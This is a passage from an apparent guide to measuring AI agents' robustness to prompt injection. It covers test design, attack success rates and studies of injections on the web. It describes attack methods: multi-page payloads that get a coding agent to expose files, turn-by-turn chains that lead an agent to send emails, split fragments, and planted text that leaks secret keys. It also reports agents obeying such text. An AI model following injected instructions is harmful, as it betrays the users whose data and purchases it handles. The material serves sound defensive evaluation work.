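Research on ordinary software gives some reason to expect that few failures need many conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to occur together to cause each failure. For example, a failure that occurs only when a microwave oven is at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes needs two conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls. No failure in any of the systems they reviewed needed more than six conditions.

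This matters because one test covers many pairs. A program with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10²⁰ combinations, but a single test includes 190 pairs of values, and one tool covered every possible pair in 180 tests. Injections are simpler because each is either on or off. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give four tests that cover every pair of values for three two-valued settings. Applied to the kettle, these tests are the four combinations in the first half of the table above.

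Those four tests would show that a failure occurs when all three injections are present, but not that the pop-up and the review cause it. Combinatorial testing is used to find failures, and NIST's *Our Research Program* lists locating the fault as a separate research area. A factorial design instead estimates how much each injection contributes.

The findings may not apply to agents for other reasons too. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as an agent's run does. A conventional program also usually fails every time the triggering conditions are present, but an agent may not. The evaluator therefore has to repeat each combination, which cancels much of the saving in test runs.

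### Shopping agents with everything varied at once

Experiments on agents' purchases show that the approach works with many features at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a general request to buy a good product of the given type.

The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, such as staplers and washing machines. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly assigned "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" tags and warnings that only a few items remained. They also varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews, so a single page could contain dozens of changes.

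To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a *conditional logit model*, in which each product's score is the sum of separate contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and other features. The probability that the agent chooses a product is e raised to the power of that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. Adding the tag to a product with a 10% chance of selection would raise that chance to 24.3%.

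The table shows how that 10% chance changes with three features, holding the others constant.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Each estimate uses between 3,756 and 3,953 pages. The researchers assigned the tags at random, so a better product was no more likely to carry "Overall Pick" than a worse one. They could therefore attribute the extra purchases to the tag, even though no page tested it alone.

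The agent saw the whole page in one screenshot, so every tag was in view before it chose. An attack test may lack this advantage, because an agent browsing a real shop might buy something before reaching an injection. The published model includes no interactions between tags, so it can't show whether "Overall Pick" works less well on a product that is also marked "Sponsored", although random assignment would allow the researchers to test this. The estimates also may not carry over to new versions of a model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

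*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to single-injection testing. Agents compared two products, at most one of which carried a persuasive message, such as a claim that it was a best seller. The basic set combined 50 pairs of products, ten messages and three conditions (no message, a message on the first product or a message on the second). Across more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, the agents responded strongly to messages, prices and ratings. But no agent saw two messages at once, so the study can't show whether an expert's recommendation makes a best-seller claim more persuasive.

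### Markers that show which injection the agent followed

An evaluator can also give each injection a *marker* (an address, code or action) that would appear in the log only if the agent followed that injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses such a check in a single-injection test. Each payload tries to make the agent use a particular piece of text, and the attack counts as successful only if that text appears in the parameters of a tool call, not just in an answer. The same check would work with several injections present if each had different text.

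As in the warranty example, a marker alone can't show whether another injection made the agent more willing to follow this one. Adding a factorial design can. Suppose the recall notice and the pop-up both link to the partner's kettle, but through different addresses, and the agent always orders through one of them. These rates are invented:

| | Notice alone | Pop-up alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
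| Orders through the notice's link | 20% | – | 35% |
| Orders through the pop-up's link | – | 30% | 25% |
| All orders for the partner's kettle | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The interaction is again 10 points, and the links show where it comes from. Adding the pop-up raises orders through the notice's link by 15 points, while adding the notice lowers orders through the pop-up's link by 5. The developer can therefore tell that the pop-up makes the agent more likely to follow the notice. Without the links, the developer would know only that the two attacks together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

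Markers can themselves affect which injection the agent follows. For example, the agent may follow one injection because its address looks more trustworthy. The evaluator can offset this by swapping the addresses between injections in half the runs. Markers also don't work for every attack. If the attacker wants the agent to give up, the log may contain no action to label.

When payloads have no markers, software can try to find them afterwards. *PromptLocate* (2025) presents a method that divides a contaminated text into segments and identifies those containing injected instructions or data. It reports accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. But finding the injected text doesn't establish that the agent acted on it.

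### Searching for several injections at once

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for injections already in an agent's environment. It checks which tools the agent can use and writes ordinary-looking requests for each one, such as asking for a full list of files. A language model reads the resulting runs for signs of an injection and revises the requests. When the tool finds an injection, it temporarily blocks it, for example by adding the text to a blacklist in the agent's prompt, and continues searching.

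One attack can hide others, for instance by ending runs early. Once the tool has found and blocked that attack, later requests can reach the others. But the blocks also change the agent, so failures in later rounds don't show how often the original agent would have failed.

The researchers tested four settings that differ in the number of compromised sources and the number of instructions. A *source* is a tool or interface the agent uses to read outside data.

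| Setting | Compromised sources | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| single_single | One | One |
| single_multi | One | Several in that source |
| multi_single | Several | One in each |
| multi_multi | Several | Several in each |

They measured *source recall*, the share of compromised sources that the tool identified, and *instruction recall*, the share of planted instructions that it recovered exactly. They compared PI-Hunter with a simulated user, another language model that talked freely with the agent. On AgentDojo's tasks, with payloads optimised by an automated attack called AgentVigil, instruction recall across five models ranged from 28% to 57% for the simulated user and from 49% to 82% for PI-Hunter. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent's model, instruction recall was 44% for the simulated user and 82% for PI-Hunter, while source recall was 26% and 83%, respectively.

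PI-Hunter therefore recovers many individual instructions but misses some on every model. He and colleagues don't report results separately for the four settings, so the figures can't show whether an injection is harder to find when others are present. In one published example from the single_multi setting, PI-Hunter recovers all six planted instructions. But the log for that example lists eight compromised sources, when the setting should have only one, so the example provides little evidence about how the number of sources affects the search.

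PI-Hunter can also recover an instruction that the agent didn't obey, because many of its requests encourage the agent to quote what it reads. For example, an agent listing files may print a malicious file name, exposing the instruction in it without acting on it. The tool is therefore better suited to measuring exposure than to attributing harmful actions. An evaluator could use it to find injections, then switch them on and off in a factorial test to see which ones change the agent's behaviour.

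### A test in stages

An evaluator with many attacks can begin with single-injection runs and then add combinations where they are most likely to matter. With ten injections for the kettle shop, a first stage of 100 clean runs and 100 runs per injection would take 1,100 runs. These runs show which attacks work alone and expose practical faults, such as a payload that the agent never reaches or a check that counts ordinary purchases as attacks.

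Ten injections form 45 pairs. The evaluator should choose among them by considering what an attacker could do, not just by pairing the most successful attacks, because two injections that fail alone may work together. For example, one seller may be able to buy both a banner and a pop-up, as in DoomArena's scenario. Other good candidates are pairs in which one injection supports the other's claim, or blocks the page so that the agent looks for a way forward.

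If the evaluator selects six pairs and runs each 100 times, this stage adds 600 runs. The earlier runs supply the other three combinations for each pair, provided that the model and the shop haven't changed. Repeating a few clean runs would help reveal such a change. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error of an interaction can reach 10 points. That is enough to detect an interaction of 30 points but not one of 10, so the evaluator should test any suspicious pair again with more runs.

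The last stage uses a few dense scenes, perhaps five versions of the shop with five injections each and 60 runs per version, for another 300 runs. The evaluator can compare each scene's error rate with the rate predicted from the single and paired results. If one scene is much worse than predicted, they can test 16 of the 32 possible combinations of its five injections (a half-fraction), with repeated runs of each. If average effects and pairwise interactions still don't explain the result, testing the other 16 combinations will show whether three or more injections interact.

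## How often do agents meet more than one attack at a time?

A test scene with five injections is realistic only if agents meet something like it in ordinary use. How often they meet several attacks at once depends on the kind of attack. Companies commonly use several dark patterns on one site, but web pages with even one prompt injection are rare.

### Dark patterns on subscription sites

Between 29 January and 2 February 2024, 27 consumer protection authorities in 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, in a review run by the international network ICPEN. They found at least one possible dark pattern on 75.7% of the sites and apps, and two or more on 66.8% (FTC, 2024; ICPEN, 2024). About 24% therefore had none, 9% had exactly one and 67% had at least two, so a test site with exactly one pattern represents the smallest group.

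The officials most often found *sneaking*, which means hiding or delaying information that could affect a purchase, and *interface interference*, such as preselecting the option that suits the business. A company can easily combine the two. A sign-up form might have a pre-ticked box for a premium plan and a fee that appears only on the last page, and an agent completing the form would meet both.

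The 67% figure probably overstates how often an agent would meet two patterns during one task. A site that hides a fee at checkout and makes cancellation difficult has two dark patterns, but an agent that only signs up meets just one. The sample is also limited to subscription services. Even so, a test of shopping agents with only one pattern per site leaves out a common situation.

### Prompt injections on public web pages

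Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had already put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Some came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, partly in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

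At that rate, an agent that opened 20 random pages per run would meet an injected page in about one run in 6,200. Real agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and higher rates on some kinds of site, including job listings and shops.

The true rate is also higher than the study could measure. A search for known English phrases misses injections that use unusual wording, are written in other languages or appear inside images. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. The archive contains few pages that require a login, so the study provides little evidence about inboxes or company documents.

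To learn more about what injections are for, the researchers added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found six objectives among the resulting 15,387 injections. One injection can have more than one objective, so the counts for the six objectives add up to more than the total.

| Objective | What the text tries to do | Injections |
|---|---|---|
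| Disruption | Make an AI system produce nonsense or damage its own work | 8,894 |
| Data protection | Stop AI systems from copying or training on the content | 4,093 |
| Bot identification | Make an AI system reveal that it is one | 3,096 |
| General override | Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Reputation manipulation | Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
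| Data theft | Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class data protection and bot identification as defensive purposes. A site owner may plant text for these purposes to keep scrapers away, without wanting to harm the agent's user. An agent that obeys the text may still fail the user's task, so an evaluator who includes defensive text has to decide beforehand whether obeying it counts as an error.

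Most people who plant injections reuse existing wording. The researchers grouped texts that shared most of their words into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all cases. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

### Several injections on one page

About 83% of the injected pages contained one injection, 17% contained two or more, and 1.2% contained six or more. These shares combine all three sources, so they describe the injections the researchers found and are not an estimate for the whole web.

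Many of the pages with several injections repeat the same text. Of the 15,387 injections, 3,665 share a page with an earlier one. At least 1,997 of these, more than half, repeat a template already on the page, based on counts for the ten most common templates. One template, an instruction for the AI system to send its user to another site, appeared 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. An evaluator would treat such repetitions as extra placements of one injection.

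The study doesn't count how many pages had injections from more than one person. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators planted 80.6% of the injections, 17.6% were in third-party content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. All the injections in third-party content came from 25 hosts, and on sites like these two strangers are much more likely to plant text on the same page than if injections were spread at random. If two unrelated groups each planted injections at random on one page in 124,000, we would expect about 0.08 pages with both among 1.2 billion.

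An agent can also meet injections from separate pages in one run. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promote a job candidate. An employer's screening agent that compares fifty applications could read several of these in one run, each from a competing candidate. Employers also plant text to detect applications written by AI, but the applicant's agent reads that text, and the employer's agent does not, so two injections on the same hiring site may never reach the same agent.

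Most of the injections on the web are also crude. The researchers took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The two closed-source models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed it in 0.6% of their runs. The models had no tools and only had to write a summary, so an agent with access to email or payments could behave differently. But if a page today contained injections from two unrelated people, most likely neither would work.

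### One attack in several parts

An attacker can deliberately place several pieces of text where an agent may read them. In the taxonomy of Chang and colleagues, a *multi-payload* attack needs complementary instructions or data from more than one payload. In their example, a coding agent is investigating a software problem. One web page contains instructions to start a local server that shares the agent's working files, then visit a second page. The second page contains instructions to open the server to the internet and send the attacker its address. The attacker gets the files only if the agent follows the instructions on both pages.

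*Divide and Inject* (2026) splits an injection into two fragments, one naming only an action and the other only its target. Neither fragment reveals the harmful goal on its own, so a test that plants just one can't show whether the agent would combine them.

Such a *distributed attack* has one author and one goal, and its parts are meant to reach the agent together. Independent attackers who happen to choose the same page each plant a complete attack, and they may want different things and not know about each other. Their attacks can help or hinder one another by accident, as in the contests between poisoning methods.

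Evaluators should test a distributed attack differently from attacks by independent attackers. For a distributed attack, they can compare runs that contain all the parts with runs that contain none. If the agent reaches the attacker's goal only when the parts are present, evaluators can attribute the result to the attack as a whole. They need to test the parts separately only to find out which ones are necessary. When the attackers are independent, evaluators also need runs with each attack alone.

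An attack with several steps doesn't necessarily have several payloads. If one page describes all the steps, Chang and colleagues classify the attack as single-payload, and a single-injection test can include it. StepJack, a benchmark that Zhuoxin Zhan, Rafiey and colleagues published in 2026, tests multi-step attacks on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. According to *Conartist* (2026), its software breaks a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless, and produces several versions of this breakdown. The software scores the versions on how well they preserve the goal and how harmless each step appears, revises them, and builds the payload from the best one.

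An agent may follow the first steps of such an attack and stop before causing harm. Evaluators should therefore record how many steps the agent completed, because counting only complete attacks would miss its early mistakes, and counting every deviation as a successful attack would exaggerate the harm.

### Attacks spread over several turns

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold during a run. In its *task injection* attacks, the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful in addition to the user's task. An agent may reject a direct instruction because it is unrelated to the user's request, so the attack software adds intermediate steps that connect the two. For example, if the user wants to add a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, the software first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, which makes sending an email look like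 a natural next step.

The researchers compared these attacks with a single message from AgentDojo that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

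The GPT-5.1 result matters most for test design. The longer attack succeeded in more than a fifth of cases, but an evaluator who used only the single message would have concluded that the model almost never follows injections.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the attack out. The single message was fixed, whereas the longer attack adapted each new payload to the agent's responses. The ASR rose when Jiang and colleagues allowed more turns and, more gradually, when they allowed more rounds of rewriting. But each extra turn also gave the attacking software another chance to adapt. An attack split into parts before the run and left unchanged would show more clearly what splitting contributes. It would also be a better model of many real attackers, such as a seller who wrote a product description last week and can't revise the next page after seeing how the agent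 responds.

Chang and colleagues warn that defences that inspect each input separately may miss a distributed attack, because each part can look harmless. In AgentLAB, however, a classifier that scanned the data returned by tools stopped most task injection attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 79.9% to 12.7% for GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% for Qwen-3. At least some parts of these attacks must have looked suspicious. The classifier was much less effective against attacks that planted false preferences in the agent's memory, where the success rate for Qwen-3 fell only from 48.0% to 41.2%.

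AgentLAB also includes attacks in which no single text asks for anything clearly harmful. For example, a user asks a shopping agent to favour low prices, and the attacker fills product descriptions and search results with text promoting other priorities, such as a certain brand. Jiang and colleagues call this *objective drifting*. It succeeded in 73.7% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 5.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates don't show how much the repetition mattered, since a single well-placed description might have changed the agent's choice too.

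Newer models may resist simple multi-step attacks much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attacks used handwritten templates, so an attacker who adapts to the agent might do better. Even for these templates, a true success rate of up to about 2% is compatible with 140 failures.

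### The normal case contains no attack

A test page with five different injections is less realistic than a page with one, because most pages contain no known injection and most injected pages contain only one. The extra attacks may also make the agent more suspicious than usual.

Ordinary pages contain many legitimate instructions from people other than the user. A shop may explain how to apply a voucher, and a software project may list the commands that install it. The agent often has to follow them to do what the user asked. If a test environment contains no useful instructions from third parties, an agent that ignores every third-party instruction gets a perfect security score and still completes its tasks.

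*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that detects such an agent. The researchers started with 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, such as repairing a damaged code repository. They moved necessary information from each user request to a place the agent was likely to look, such as a code comment or command output. This information is the *cue*. They placed a *distractor* beside it. The distractor is an unrelated instruction to do something unnecessary, such as creating an extra file. The distractors were harmless, and following one left a trace that software could detect.

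*Cue utilisation* is how often the agent completes the task after the cue has appeared, counting only tasks it could solve when given the full request. *Distraction resistance* is how often it ignores a distractor that has appeared. The *task alignment* score is the product of these two rates. The researchers ran each of ten models three times on each task, and the cue appeared in 78% to 90% of runs, depending on the model.

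| Model | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at using the cue, but it also followed the distractor in 73% of the runs where it encountered one. In many runs, the models finished the user's task and also did the unrelated one. A test that checked only whether the user's task was complete would have missed this.

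The combined score isn't the share of runs in which an agent both used the cue and ignored the distractor. If GPT-5.5's two rates applied to the same runs, it could have done both in 12% to 27% of them. Following a harmless distractor is weaker evidence of a security problem than leaking a password, because an agent that creates an extra file might still refuse to reveal a secret.

Mavali and colleagues also tested six defences against prompt injection. The defences made agents less likely to follow the distractor, but often stopped agents from using the cue as well. An evaluator who measured only how often agents followed the distractor would have seen an improvement in security and missed the reduced use of the cue.

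Each run contains two planted texts, but only the distractor gives the agent an instruction that doesn't serve the user's request. The benchmark is therefore close to a single-injection design in a more realistic environment. An evaluator could do the same in the kettle shop by adding a genuine notice that the user's voucher works only with a certain delivery option. The agent would have to use the notice and reject the false recall. If it failed, there would still be only one injection that could have caused the failure.

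### Which attackers call for several injections

A test must include several payloads when the attack depends on all of its parts. Including several is also appropriate when one party controls several places that the agent will visit. For example, a company that designs its own checkout can combine dark patterns, and the review of subscription sites suggests that most companies using any dark pattern use at least two.

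The case for testing with several independent attackers is strongest where many people can write to the same place and gain from influencing the same decision, as in marketplaces, job applications and an agent's shared memory. The evaluator should give these attackers competing goals, because rival sellers or candidates would not normally promote the same choice.

A single injection is enough to model an outsider who can write to only one place, such as the sender of one email or the author of one review. It also reasonably models most injected pages found so far on the public web. An agent that reads thousands of pages may eventually meet many attacks, but if it meets them in separate runs, that doesn't justify putting them all in one test run.

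## What can a robustness number from each design claim?

A single-injection ASR estimates how often the agent reaches the attacker's goal in a run with one injection of the kind tested, averaged over the tasks, payloads and surfaces the evaluator chose. Attacks in separate runs can't combine unless the agent keeps a memory between them, but the chance that at least one works still grows with every run, and the ASR doesn't measure that chance.

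### An average over the evaluator's choices

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. The study put a unique code in each payload, so that software could follow the payload through the logs. These are the results for the model DeepSeek Chat with no defence:

| Where the payload was, or what it asked for | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| A record already in the agent's memory | 0 of 24 |
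| A tool's response, such as a web page | 8 of 8 |
| A web page that one agent summarised for another | 8 of 8 |
| A request to gain extra permissions before acting | 1 of 28 |

The overall ASR is 25% (17 of 68). Weighting each row equally would give 51%, with no change in the agent's behaviour. Neither figure is close to the rate in any single row.

A single-injection ASR also differs from the chance that an agent will be compromised in use. At the rate of injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that opens 20 random web pages per run would meet an injected page in about one run in 6,200. If its ASR were 5%, it would obey an injection in about one run in 124,000. The ASR greatly overstates the risk for this agent but understates it for one that reads an inbox full of malicious emails, so it isn't an upper bound on the risk.

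The test environment can make the measured attack success rate too high or too low. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that automatically review proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It tried 69 attack routes in real GitHub workflows and in three simulations. Fourteen worked in the real workflows. The simulation built on AgentDojo predicted only four of those, and it also predicted success for eight routes that failed in the real workflows. In some of the missed attacks, the simulated agent followed the payload but found nothing to steal, because the simulation lacked a file in which the real workflow stores a login token. AgentDojo wasn't designed for this setting, so the result shows the risk of applying its scores elsewhere, not a fault in the benchmark.

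An attack success rate from a concurrent-injection design supports an even narrower claim, because it describes one bundle of attacks and doesn't show which attacks in it are more effective. Models may also rank differently on other bundles. In DoomArena's shopping tests, adding a banner to a pop-up changed which model looked safer.

### From one exposure to many

If an agent obeys each of n injections independently with probability p, the probability that it obeys at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this is 40% for 10 injections and 64% for 20. An agent with a low attack success rate in a benchmark can therefore still be at high risk if it reads many injections.

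The outcomes are often not independent. Suppose the 5% average comes from a benchmark in which the agent obeys half of the injections on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. If the agent encounters 20 injections during one task, the chance that it obeys at least one is nearly 100% for the vulnerable tasks and zero for the others, or about 10% on average. If it encounters one injection in each of 20 randomly chosen tasks, the chance is again 64%. Outcomes can also be correlated because payloads are similar, since an agent that has ignored 19 fake recall notices will probably ignore the twentieth too.

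Interactions, such as the one between the two advertisements in DoomArena's shop, can change the risk in the opposite direction. A calculation based on single-injection results does not account for them.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* gives an example of a combined rate that nobody measured. The study placed a payload in the response to one of an agent's first five tool calls. It used 20 tasks, each designed around three tool calls, and tested each once at each position. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

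| Position of the payload | Runs in which the agent reached it | Of those, runs in which it obeyed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second call | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third call | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth call | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth call | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

The ASR falls mainly because the agent often finished before it reached the later payloads. The share of exposed runs in which the agent obeyed the payload also falls, but the later rows contain too few exposed runs to show how quickly. The two zeros at the bottom are based on five exposures in total.

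The paper then considers an attacker who puts the payload in every tool response, and gives a worst-case ASR of 75%. This figure comes from testing the payload in one position at a time, not from running the combined attack. In 15 of the 20 tasks, the payload worked in at least one position. The 75% is a sensible prediction if the copies don't affect one another. Treating the three successful positions as independent gives a similar figure, 71%.

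But the prediction depends on three tasks in which the agent resisted the payload at the first position and obeyed it only at a later one. In the combined attack, the agent would already have rejected one copy before reaching the next. Tests of one position at a time can't show whether it would reject the next copy too or comply because of the repetition.

The results of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* imply that an attacker who could choose both the wording and the position would succeed in at least 16 of the 20 tasks, or 80%, even if the two did not interact. The paper calls 75% an upper limit, on the ground that the other five tasks resisted every wording at every position. But it tested alternative wordings only at the first position, and its counts contradict the claim. The original wording never worked in two of the four tasks about deleting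 data, but a wording that presented the request as helpful worked in three of the four, so it must have worked in at least one of the five tasks described as resistant.

### Repeated attempts are not simultaneous attacks

An attacker can also try one payload, see what the agent does, and try a better one in a fresh run. Each run still contains only one injection, so it is easy to tell which injection succeeded. But the attacker learns from earlier attempts, so the formula for independent exposures may not apply. The score depends on whether the evaluator counts successful attempts or scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

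The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* shows how far these measures can differ. Each scenario had a single place for a payload. Participants could see the conversation up to that point, knew which harmful action to aim for, and could revise a payload after reading the agent's response. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer.

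The published ASRs are the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, and they range from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The table compares them with two other measures for the models with the lowest and highest ASRs.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Success of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |
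| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% | 100% |

All three rows rank the two models in the same order, but they measure different things. The first row includes rough drafts and weak ideas, so it depends on who took part and how carefully they prepared. Across all models, participants succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts but 12.8% of the attempts they chose to submit for judging. The second row uses only attacks with some record of success. The third depends on how long people kept trying. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

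The competition also shows the effect of shared weaknesses. Participants made an average of about 324 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in each of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. Successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, either because those were easier or because participants made more of their attempts there.

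An attack that breaks a scenario once may not work again. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. One success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a developer who wants to know how often a particular email would fool the agent needs results from repeated runs with that email.

The paper describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants had more information than most real attackers would. But a more capable attacker could still exceed them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) replaced the human participants with 16 AI agents, which worked in eight teams of two and could read one another's notes and best results. Each agent had up to 20 attempts per scenario, or 320 in total, and the search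 ended early if an agent found a payload that worked.

The test has 100 scenarios, each with one place for a payload. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record a blood pressure reading. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt. The model named in each column heading ran the attacking agents.

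| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

The top row gives three robustness scores for the same model on the same scenarios. An evaluator who used the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 attempts would have reported perfect resistance. The order of the models barely changes between columns, so the test can still compare them, but a single score means little unless the evaluator names the attacker and the number of attempts it was allowed.

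Gemini 4 Argon's result in the last column means that the swarm found a working payload in 34 of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. It doesn't mean that a single injection succeeds 34% of the time. If every attempt had the same 0.09% chance of success, 87% of the scenarios would be expected to remain unbroken after 150 attempts and 74% after 320. Only 66% remained unbroken after 320, perhaps because the attacking agents learned from their earlier attempts, although with 100 scenarios random variation could explain some of the difference.

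Some attackers could approach such a budget by testing attacks on their own copy of a commercial agent. They could make hundreds of attempts there and then send the victim one polished email, so the victim's agent would receive only one injection in one run. A seller who can't see how buyers' agents respond would learn much more slowly, and a low budget would describe that seller better.

Kurakin and colleagues used harmless attacker goals to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that would record a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to send someone's password to a stranger. The researchers also switched off the defences that normally run outside the Gemini models. Their results are therefore good evidence that frontier models still follow planted instructions, but poor evidence of how often a complete product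 would leak data.

### The surface is part of the score

Sakib and colleagues compared agents' results across surfaces and found that the order of 35 of 78 pairs of models reversed. They also calculated how much a test of tool outputs alone would underestimate each model's risk. For each model, they took the higher of its rates on tool outputs and tool descriptions and subtracted the rate on tool outputs. The median difference across 13 models was only 1.4 percentage points, so testing tool descriptions as well would have changed little for most of them. The average was 9.1 points, mostly because the difference was 65.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.4 points for GPT-5.4.

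An evaluator may be able to predict which surface needs more attention. The researchers identified each model's weaker surface in three of AgentDojo's four environments, then checked whether the same surface was weaker in the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of cases. This approach saves some testing, but a wrong prediction could still hide a serious weakness.

Sakib and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses both surfaces at once, and the higher of the two separate rates is not the rate for such an attacker.

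Wang's results for DeepSeek Chat are similar, with no successes in 24 runs through memory and successes in all eight runs through tool responses. The tasks also differed between these tests, unlike in the comparison by Sakib and colleagues, so the surface may not explain the whole gap.

How well a defence works also depends on the surface attacked. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, repeating the user's request to the model greatly reduced the success of attacks in tool outputs but left much more risk from tool descriptions. A filter that also read the descriptions reduced both. Wang tested a detector that examined an agent's outgoing queries, but the payloads arrived in tool responses. The detector prevented none of these attacks on GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek Chat in eight runs per model. A low ASR for a defended agent therefore supports a claim only about the surfaces the evaluator attacked.

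### What zero successes can rule out

Observing no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. A *95% Wilson interval* is a standard estimate of the range of true rates compatible with a result. For n runs without a success, its upper end is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times and note that no successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 43.4%. Five successes in five runs is compatible with a rate as low as 56.6%.

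The table's third column shows what the upper end would mean for an agent that encounters 20 independent injections of the same kind.

| Runs, all without a success | Highest compatible rate per injection | Chance of at least one success in 20 exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 16% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 0.26% | 5% |

If an attack fails 100 times in a row, the results still leave open a better-than-even chance that at least one of 20 such attacks would work. To rule out a chance above 5%, the evaluator would need about 1,500 runs without a success, counting only runs in which the agent read the injection. Repeating one attack narrows the range of plausible success rates only for that attack, and a different wording may have a different rate.

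Small samples can still establish large differences. In one test by Isbarov and colleagues, an instruction to reveal a secret key failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models when it was placed in the description of a proposed code change. The same instruction succeeded in all five runs when it was in a configuration file that the agent's software treated as trusted guidance. The plausible ranges for the two success rates don't overlap, so five runs of each are enough to show that where the instruction was placed affected the outcome.

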